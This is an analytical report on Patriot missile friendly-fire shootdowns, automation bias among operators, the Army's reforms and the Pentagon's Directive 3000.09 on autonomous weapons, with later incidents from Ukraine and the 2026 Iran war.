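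White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and he tried to evade them. They destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later, his father said in interviews. In that time, a crew that knew about the error could still have destroyed the missiles in flight. The crew could also have checked the track before the launch. According to Riggs, pressing one tab on the display would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anybody looked.

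About 100 miles to the south, another crew, Alpha Battery, saw the second F/A-18 change on its screens from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that the officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet flew on. They were further from the front and had more time. The next day, Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not shoot.

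These details come from unnamed sources, and nobody can check them against an electronic record because, Riggs reports, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. CENTCOM's investigators also had to reconstruct the engagement without recorder data.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board set up a task force in August 2003 to review how Patriot had performed in the war. The task force judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas assigned to it. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the task force considered the ninth a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* counts all nine as destroyed.

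Patriot's record of nine out of nine measures how well it hit the missiles it engaged, not how many it should have engaged. Iraq launched more than nine missiles, and a CENTCOM spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that batteries did not fire at six others because of where they were likely to land. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* found that the Army's history did not fully account for several missiles that Patriot had failed to target.

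The task force often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three broad weaknesses. One was Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly". It had also failed in many exercises, and the members were puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough repair. They recommended additional protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

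The air-defence network was also far less connected than commanders tended to assume. Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft did not reliably exchange tracks or agree on which tracks were the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone". In July 2003, Government Executive described an Army briefing with similar findings. The briefing warned that too few aircraft were positively identified in tests in the region, and that too many simultaneous queries could overload the aircraft's IFF equipment.

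The task force found the last weakness in Patriot itself, whose operating protocol was "largely automatic" and whose operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but this war had only nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

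### Two errors and nine missiles

Hawley observes that two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. He calls all 11 ballistic-missile engagements, although the crew who shot down the Tornado believed it was an anti-radiation missile. Two in 11 is 18%, an alarming proportion for any weapon, but two errors in 41,000 sorties is one for every 20,500 flights, which sounds very safe. Both figures are correct, and they differ because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

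If *N* is the number of friendly sorties, *f* the chance of a mistaken engagement per sortie and *M* the number of real missiles engaged, the share of engagements that are mistakes is *Nf* / (*Nf* + *M*). In 2003, *Nf* was 2 and *M* was 9, so the share was about 18%. If Iraq had launched a hundred times as many missiles and Patriot had engaged 900 of them, with the same friendly sorties and the same error rate, the share would have been 2 in 902, or about 0.2%.

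| Real missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Sorties per mistake | Share of engagements that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (actual) | 2 | 20,500 | 18% |
| 900 | 2 | 20,500 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 0.09 on average | 450,000 | 1% |

The software, crews and rules are identical in the top two rows. In the bottom row, Patriot again faces only nine missiles, but mistakes must be no more than 1% of its engagements. To meet that limit, it would have to be about 22 times less likely to fire at a friendly aircraft on any given flight. A weapon can therefore appear to discriminate well in a heavy attack but poorly in a war with few real targets, which is the mismatch the Defense Science Board identified.

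Holding the error rate constant is a simplification. In a war with 900 missiles, the rate could be lower if commanders kept aircraft away from the batteries, but it could also be higher because crews would be busier and more tired. Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If mistakes happen independently, two in 41,000 sorties gives a 95% confidence interval of about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

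Sorties are also a crude measure of exposure. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, and each radar could observe an aircraft many times. The task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If each of the 60 fire units had observed every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and two mistakes would be fewer than one per million. But an average over all flights is a poor guide to the danger for an aircraft that is descending towards a battery when its IFF is not working. The Tornado was in that position, and nobody has published how many other aircraft were.

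Counting only shots also understates the computer's mistakes, because most of those mistakes did not lead to a launch. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. If there were 200, and the only real missiles Patriot tracked were the nine it engaged and the six it let pass, about 93% of the apparent missiles were false. Crews who knew this could reasonably doubt what they saw. One soldier told Riggs that he had initially wondered whether the first Iraqi missile of the war was real. Alpha Battery saved an aircraft because it had such doubts, but they could also have led a crew to let a real missile through.

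The 18% figure alone does not show that automatic mode was the wrong choice. A single Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in 1991, and three airmen died in the two mistaken engagements of 2003, so a defence that prevented one such strike could have saved more lives than were lost to its mistakes. It is more useful to compare automatic mode with per-shot approval on the same batteries. They had only nine missiles to engage in 30 days, so saturation was not a problem, and requiring approval would have had little downside wherever the crew had enough time to check the track. Approval would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had made the decision to fire themselves.

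### Postol's false targets

CENTCOM's summary did not explain why operators mistook White's jet for a much faster missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol argues that batteries placed close together may have created false targets for one another. Postol, an MIT professor, had challenged the Army's claims about Patriot after the 1991 war.

A radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return. When two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate the same aircraft, one can receive the echo of its own pulse and, slightly later, an echo of the other's. If it processes the later echo as its own, it registers a second object farther away in the same direction. Postol gives the extra path as *c* d*t* + d*R*, where *c* is the speed of light, d*t* is the difference in time between the two radars' pulses and d*R* is the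 difference in the distances the pulses travel. The false target, or ghost, appears half that distance beyond the aircraft, because the radar halves the path length to account for the pulse's trip out and back.

In Postol's example, the other pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late. Light travels 30 km in that time, or 15 km each way, so the ghost appears 15 km beyond the aircraft. The beam points upwards, so the ghost also appears higher. If the aircraft is 20 km from the radar and 10 km up, the ghost is 35 km away and, ignoring the curve of the Earth, 17.5 km up. Because the ghost stays in line with the aircraft but is 1.75 times as far away, it also appears to cross the sky 1.75 times as fast. Any drift in the delay adds to its apparent speed along the beam. Postol calculates that, for some aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent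 closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as Iraq's Al Samoud.

Several pieces of evidence support the idea. Soldiers first saw the false tracks in Kuwait, where batteries were crowded together. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, said in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriots so close together. Hawley, writing from inside the Army more than a decade later, also attributes the false track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference with the radar, but he does not say that another Patriot caused the interference. The idea is still an "informed guess", because Postol had to estimate where the batteries stood from a briefing slide, and with the recorders broken he had no radar data to test the geometry against.

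The theory would also change the explanation of the F/A-18 shootdown. CENTCOM's account is that the batteries tracked White's aircraft and misidentified it, whereas Hawley's is that they fired at a missile that did not exist. The PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own radar as it nears its target, and on this account it found the jet while searching for the missile. Riggs's sources offer some support for this version, because they reported that the command centre's screen showed both the missile track and a separate unknown object. If Hawley is right, better IFF might not have saved White, because a query directed at the false track would have got no answer even if the equipment aboard White's aircraft was working.

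Postol told MIT Technology Review that interceptors had made large course corrections to reach both aircraft, and concluded that something was also wrong with their homing. His account fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. The RAF board, which had the Tornado's data recorder and the Patriot crew's testimony, found that the aircraft's own flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so that shot can be explained without a ghost. Postol had earlier offered a different theory. In April 2003, he suggested to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that Patriot was misreading IFF signals, and argued that with Iraq's air force grounded there was no reason ever to fire at an aircraft. A rule against firing at aircraft would not have protected either jet, because the computer had labelled both as missiles.

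### Who was to blame

Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the director and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders expected. His argument is persuasive for the few seconds after launch, when the crews believed that a missile was about to hit one of them, but less so for the order itself, because a person who controls several batteries ought to know which mode they are in. Still, if a routine order can fire a missile when the person giving it has forgotten one setting, the design and the procedures deserve at least as much of the blame.

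CENTCOM found that soldiers had broken procedures for bringing the launchers to launch status, according to NBC News Clone, though its summary didn't say which. In December 2004 a spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He told Riggs that the Army had known friendly aircraft were appearing on Patriot screens as missiles and should have warned Navy and Air Force pilots.

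A Raytheon spokesman pointed out to MIT Technology Review that two of the main weaknesses identified by the Defense Science Board, in identification and in awareness of the wider battle, were not limited to Patriot. He did not mention the remaining one, which concerned Patriot's own software, displays and operating philosophy. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of weapons testing, thought the software was the main problem and doubted that Raytheon understood it well enough. Postol put more weight on the Army's failure to look for faults and correct them. The evidence from Jordan and Kuwait supports him on that point, whatever caused the false tracks, because soldiers had been reporting them up the chain of command every day before the first aircraft was lost.

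## Why operators miss the machine's errors, and what the Army changed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep Patriot crews vigilant. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Boards of inquiry had already examined the 2003 shootdowns step by step, but Vane wanted to know how such incidents had become almost inevitable in the air-defence branch. His request started the Patriot Vigilance project, which Hawley led and summarised in 2007.

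### The project's causal model

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They presented their findings as a chain of causes.

The problem starts with "undisciplined automation", which means automating functions without regard for the effect on the people who work with them. Patriot's designers left operators the tasks the computer could not handle. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether a person could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and the computer would be together.

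The Army then made matters worse by not acting on its own test results, which showed that Patriot misclassified tracks, and by having what an inquiry called "blind faith in technology". When developers did address the misclassifications, they looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence.

Training came next in the chain. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up and packing away the battery, by repeating a fixed routine. Evaluators scored the routines, so crews who performed them well believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The personnel system also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's control shelter, where soldiers make the firing decisions. According to the model, crews were therefore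 likely to trust the computer too much even before the war began.

The model is plausible, but the team worked backwards from two accidents without a comparison group, so they can't show how much each cause contributed. Alpha Battery, which checked the flight data and spared the second F/A-18, offers a rough comparison. Its crew had the same kind of equipment but more time, and its soldiers had learned to be suspicious after weeks of false missile tracks. The model explains why the Army had not taught crews to doubt the system, but not why some crews learned to do so anyway.

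### How supervision breaks down

Vigilance fades because watching for something that rarely happens is hard mental work. In the 30 days of the 2003 war, about 60 Patriot batteries engaged nine real missiles. If only one battery engaged each missile, the average battery engaged one every 200 days. Automation can also add to the operators' work, because a more complex system has more components to monitor.

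Vane's description doesn't fit every battery. Riggs's soldiers in Kuwait saw false missiles on their screens day after day. Their difficulty was telling a rare real missile from the false ones, and staying alert would not have been enough to solve that.

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. It can lead operators to stop checking, or to follow a recommendation without thinking, as the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did. How harshly to judge them depends partly on how long they had. The RAF board put it at about a minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The crew could have examined the track in a minute, but ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or refusing the computer's recommendation. The RAF board had the crew's testimony, so its figure is probably more accurate, although the two figures may measure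 different parts of the engagement.

A long run of success encourages the bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets one classification in a thousand wrong and that an operator handles 50 during a posting. About 95% of operators would finish without seeing an error. If postings were four times as long, 82% still would not see one. Experience alone is therefore a poor way to learn when to distrust a reliable system, and instructors have to put errors into the training.

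Confusion about the active mode contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Battalion headquarters ordered launchers brought to "ready", which caused a battery to fire because the battery had set its system to automatic mode. Crews had had at most ten days to get used to keeping launchers in standby. To address this kind of gap, Hawley's team recommended that Vane re-examine the relationships between levels of command, as well as the operators' roles and the automation.

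Operators can also lose situational awareness, which the project defined in the standard way as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next. The crew that fired on the Tornado perceived a track, but they did not understand that it was an aircraft descending towards a friendly base, and they expected it to hit them. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, the Tornado was one of a pair and the other aircraft's IFF was working. A crew who knew this would have been more likely to overrule the computer.

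Automation makes the problem worse because, when something goes wrong, operators who have not been running the engagement have to work out what is happening. Hawley takes Vane's "one minute of panic" to mean this rush to catch up. But automation was only part of the trouble in the Tornado case, because without a data link even a crew making every decision itself would have lacked information about nearby aircraft.

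Finally, people lose skills when a machine does the work. Hawley's main example is airline-style automation, which can erode pilots' ability to fly by hand. The Patriot evidence is mostly about skills that crews never acquired. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. The remaining drills taught routines, and Hawley argues that this made the operators as "brittle" as the software. Operators trained this way are poor backups, because the computer most needs help in unusual situations.

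### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot Vigilance project inferred automation bias from documents, interviews and observation, but experiments can test for it more directly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task resembling part of a Patriot operator's job. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

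People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore replace a military operator's caution with unjustified confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge and did not assign anyone to a course, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the groups. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake.

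*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Average scores were 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

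That gap probably overstates the bias. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so the other doctors scored lower partly because they had less help and partly because the errors misled them. A group with no advice would have separated the two effects. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that professionals with some AI training will catch a mistake that is stated confidently. The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, which is far more time per case than a missile crew has per track.

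Neither experiment reproduces the conditions facing a crew at the end of a long shift with a missile apparently heading for it. The experiments make Hawley's diagnosis more believable, but they can't be used to estimate how often a Patriot crew would accept a false track.

### "De facto" automatic and "meaningless" control

Hawley wrote in 2017 that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American air-defence weapons have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers will claim to have met it even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. If the operator never rejects a false track, the crew adds nothing to the computer's accuracy, whichever mode the system is in.

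Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because a battery that needs approval for each shot still won't fire if its crew does nothing. Bad training makes approvals less meaningful but doesn't remove that safeguard. Hawley is right, though, that requiring a button press doesn't prove that anyone has made a judgement.

Although he recommends better training, he is no longer sure what would be adequate for supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are bad at staying vigilant and keeping track of a situation they don't control. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, better training should reduce missed errors, but commanders still shouldn't count on the supervisor to catch any given error.

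Bode and Watts similarly argue that human control of air defence is increasingly "meaningless", partly because the systems work too fast and the tasks are too complex for operators to deliberate. They argue that control has also shrunk as militaries handed machines one task after another and came to regard the operator's smaller role as normal. In their view, this has created an unspoken standard for acceptable human control, which could undermine negotiations on autonomous weapons before governments have openly agreed on a standard.

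Their conditions for real control are more precise than "positive human control". Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them. They also need to be able to scrutinise the machine's decision and abort the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met almost none of these conditions, because the Army had not taught them about misclassification, they had no data link, and their training had discouraged them from questioning the system.

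Bode and Watts want international law to make these conditions hard limits. If the limits were applied strictly to each target, they would rule out some defences that few people object to. A Phalanx operator has no time to scrutinise a supersonic missile that will hit in a few seconds. The ship's crew can use its judgement earlier, when it chooses when and where to put the gun on automatic, but Bode and Watts regard control at the moment of use as decisive. Their position is easier to defend when Patriot engages aircraft, because crews then often have minutes.

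Bode and Watts also have weaker evidence that control has steadily declined than that it sometimes fails. They examined in detail four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Such cases show how operators make mistakes, but not how often operators prevent them. American commanders tightened control over Patriot after 2003, so the change has not all been in one direction. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries have made tactical changes, but complain that none of these led militaries to fundamentally reconsider whether to keep adding automation.

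### What the Army changed after 2003

Hawley considers the most important change to be that the Army accepted Patriot is not always right. It added more oversight to the decisions before a launch, while the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track.

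The Army also developed a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems that had contributed to the shootdowns. The release came with a proposal for a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis ship. If the centre worked, the decision to fire would move there from the crews in the shelters. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle. The centre was expected to give a better picture of the situation, but the Army still had to show that a larger team could decide quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile.

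Hawley's team watched a unit prepare to test the new arrangement in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers finished their scheduled training but did not reach the required level of performance. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the lost tracks and broken network connections that can lead to them.

Because the operators were poorly prepared, the test was a better guide to how the software would perform with the operators the Army was producing than with experts. The Army's evaluators concluded that Build 6 demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems. He also objects that the Army classified soldiers' performance in such tests as a matter of support for the system rather than as part of how well the system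 worked. That classification made it easy to blame failures on training and leave them for somebody else to fix.

By Hawley's account, much of this was still unfixed in 2017. Training was not much longer, and most changes were additions to old courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised for.

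He also blamed the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Developers fix the detailed requirements at the start and leave most of the serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete. If the evaluation then shows that operators can't supervise the system properly, there is seldom time or money to redesign it. Retraining the crew is then the only affordable remedy, whether or not it can solve the problem.

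The Cove, an Australian Army website, applies the lessons of the Tornado case to NASAMS, a surface-to-air missile system that Australia is bringing into service. It warns that crews must learn why the system makes a recommendation and when to reject it. Building that expertise takes several years, but militaries usually move people between jobs to broaden their careers. The site suggests borrowing the career model of Australian army aviation, so that operators could stay with the system and still be promoted.

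Some fixes are quicker and cheaper than producing experienced operators. The Tornado's crew had followed the IFF checks then in force, but those checks did not require the aircraft's equipment to answer a real challenge. According to The Cove, pre-flight procedures changed almost immediately in 2003. This change would help even when the crew on the ground trusted the computer too much.

### Friendly fire since 2024

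Later friendly-fire cases could show whether the reforms worked, but only if a ground-based system fired and its firing mode is known. No public case from Ukraine or the 2026 fighting with Iran meets both conditions.

On 26 August 2024, a Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a large Russian drone and missile attack, killing the pilot, Oleksii Mes. Ukraine's president dismissed the air force commander within days, and American experts joined the investigation (Novikov and Arhirova, 2024). The cause remains disputed. The Kyiv Independent (2024) cited a Telegraph report that early findings pointed to a Patriot battery, and a New York Times report in which two senior American military officials called that unlikely.

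In February 2025, a Wall Street Journal column again blamed a Patriot. According to Oliynyk (2025), in *WSJ*, the column argued that the Patriots sent to Ukraine lacked a working Link 16 connection, which would have helped them recognise the aircraft. Ukraine had not confirmed that a Patriot was responsible. If the column is right, the case resembles the loss of the Tornado, because the unit that shot it down also lacked a data link. Poor connections between units would then be a likelier cause than automation bias. The public accounts don't establish whether a Patriot fired or, if one did, whether it was in automatic mode.

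Friendly aircraft and air-defence batteries in Ukraine have many chances to interfere with each other. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) reports that air defence is the Ukrainian fighters' most common mission, because Russia launches several large waves of drones and missiles in a typical week. The fighters are therefore often in the air while ground batteries are looking for targets.

The Iran war produced a clearer case of friendly fire, but the weapon involved is less relevant here. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers took to mean ground-based missiles. Commentary in New Lines used the incident to warn about AI systems while the investigation was still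 open.

Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The War Zone could not confirm the story but found it consistent with the visible damage and with the crews' survival, since a large surface-to-air missile would probably have done more harm. If the report is correct, a pilot made the mistake, so the case is not evidence of how well people supervise an automatic battery.

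On 9 March 2026, an explosion injured 32 civilians in a residential area of Bahrain. The US military initially said that an Iranian drone had hit the neighbourhood, but Bahrain's government later said that a Patriot had helped to intercept a drone there (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with moderate to high confidence that American forces had operated the interceptor, and they found no drone debris at the site. Nobody has reported that the battery mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and the published accounts do not establish which mode it was in, so the incident is better evidence of the danger of intercepting targets over a city than of operators missing the machine's errors.

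On 4 December 2026, another American aircraft fired on an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the F-16's pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon would now say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Anyone searching official records for such cases will need to use both terms.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in operations against Iran as of early October and attributed only the three F-15Es to friendly fire. That is mildly encouraging for Patriot, given how many missiles and drones air defences faced, but the list is incomplete evidence. It does not give a cause for each of the 45 Reaper drones listed, and a mistaken shot at an uncrewed aircraft would probably attract less attention.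 Restrictions on who may order a shot could also have prevented accidents even if operators were no better at spotting errors than in 2003.

### Whether such accidents are avoidable

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious failures are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where each event quickly triggers the next. Small faults will eventually combine into a disaster before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. For example, commanders adopted the Patriot launchers' standby setting as a safeguard after the Tornado shootdown, and it became part of the sequence that destroyed the F/A-18.

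Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that run dangerous technologies with remarkably few accidents, such as nuclear submarines, air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these organisations expect trouble and look for small signs of it. Scharre places Aegis crews in this group because of how they write, test and practise their firing rules. Hawley says Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

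The accident record cannot easily settle the argument, because a low accident count during a quiet period is weak evidence of reliability. Aegis went decades without another disaster like that of the *Vincennes* before the *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets. That gap gives the high-reliability view only limited support, because for much of it Aegis ships fired few missiles in combat, and captains could spend months with their automatic rules switched off. Patriot's record after 2003 calls for the same caution, because no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came and batteries had lost the authority to fire on their own.

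Hawley uses both theories. He calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", but some of his own evidence suggests they were less surprising than the term implies. A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's inquiry read Hawley's 1992 paper and told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Tests had also revealed the misclassifications. Perrow's theory is about interactions that people fail to foresee, but people had foreseen the main errors in this case and the Army had not acted on the warnings.

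Hawley's explanation is that specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error a system will produce but bad at predicting when errors will occur or how many there will be. The Army could therefore have made these shootdowns much less likely by telling crews about the faults and training them to check, but it could not have eliminated the risk while batteries had permission to fire near friendly aircraft.

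The two theories still lead to different priorities. If Perrow is right, commanders should expect an automatic weapon's supervisors to fail occasionally, which is a reason to limit what the weapon can hit, while the high-reliability view supports investing in the supervisors. Hawley notes that several of the organisations with the best records had to build their own subcultures, often in conflict with their larger institutions. To do the same for Patriot, the Army would have to exempt its crews from the job rotations that govern most soldiers' careers.

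## The rules that permit automatic fire and the ways permission is withdrawn

If even good supervisors sometimes miss a machine's errors, it matters a lot who can permit a weapon to fire by itself and how quickly they can withdraw that permission. American forces grant permission at several levels, and a weapon may fire automatically only with permission at every level.

Pentagon officials set weapons policy years before any battle, deciding which kinds of weapon the services may develop and field. The rules of engagement for a particular campaign then define when a unit may fire and at what targets. Within those rules, a commander decides how much authority to delegate to subordinates or a computer. An Aegis captain does this by activating doctrine statements, while a Patriot battery works under a weapons control status such as "tight" or "free".

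Self-defence applies at all of these levels. American standing rules of engagement give unit commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against an attack or a demonstrated intent to attack, without waiting for approval from above. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed they were defending their unit. The principle is hard to fault, because a battery can't wait for headquarters to reply when a missile is heading towards it. But it depends on the crew's belief that they are under attack, and a Patriot crew bases that belief largely on information from the computer. When the computer misclassifies a descending aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery, the crew has both a target and a reason to think they may shoot at it.

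### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

Work recalls that by 2009 weapon designers were asking the Pentagon how much autonomy it would allow. The Department of Defense answered with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Scharre's working group drafted. The latest public version is from 2023.

Under both versions, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if someone is watching and can override it, so the definition covers Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although its computer may find, identify and rank them first. The 2023 text adds that a specific group means something like one particular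 flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a model of aircraft. A captain who activates a rule against every fast, low track has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense.

By these definitions, the battery that shot down the Tornado was operating semi-autonomously, and the one that fired at Lieutenant White's F/A-18 was operating autonomously. The directive requires testing, understandable controls and trained operators for both kinds of weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders must also understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions. Patriot crews in 2003 did not understand those limitations.

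Both kinds must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work points out that the directive does not require a person to approve each shot or even watch the weapon, although many people read the phrase that way. It sets up a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including weapons that nobody supervises once they are active. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2023 revision did not add it. Even so, an official was still using the phrase to describe the directive in June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

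The vagueness is practical, since requiring human approval for every shot would make Phalanx useless against a supersonic missile. But a standard that changes with the weapon is hard to enforce, because an official can nearly always point to some earlier human decision and call it appropriate.

### Senior review and the exemption for air defence

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they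 also check that programmers can correct unexpected behaviour quickly. That check would have been useful for Patriot in 1991, when corrected software reached Dhahran ten days after its release and a day after a Scud missile hit a barracks there.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that no weapon had been required to go through it as of March 2019, and that after the revision Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell the outlet about any specific weapon.

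Air defence can largely avoid the review. Both versions exempt operator-supervised autonomous weapons intended for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they do not select people as targets. The exemption therefore requires a person on the loop, which the directive as a whole does not. It suits missile defence because it covers the situations in which waiting for a person is most dangerous. Exempt weapons still need the Pentagon's ordinary approvals, testing and legal review.

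The conditions concern how the military intends to use the weapon, so a mistaken shot does not breach them. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode against ballistic missiles fits the exemption well, but its computer can still classify a friendly jet as a missile. The ban on targeting people does not protect aircrew either, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel" (equipment) targets, and Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, gives aircraft as an example.

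### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Same words |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon works as intended | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exempt defence of crewed bases | Static defence | Static defence, including by networked weapons located elsewhere |
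| Exempt defence of crewed ships and vehicles | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or networked |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Needs senior review | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select new targets themselves | No equivalent clause |
| Modified autonomous weapons | No detailed rule | New review if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
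| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though another clause still requires legal reviews |

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He said the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also saw more clarification than substantial change. That is fair for most of the directive, but some changes are stricter. Scharre, for instance, reads the limit on area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without bounds.

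The exemption for air defence, though, grew. The old text covered weapons located with the people they defended, who could walk over and shut down a malfunctioning gun. Under the new text, the supervisor of a networked weapon may be far away and depend on a data link. An operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, be designed to let operators intervene. That doesn't guarantee that the link will work when they need it, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link.

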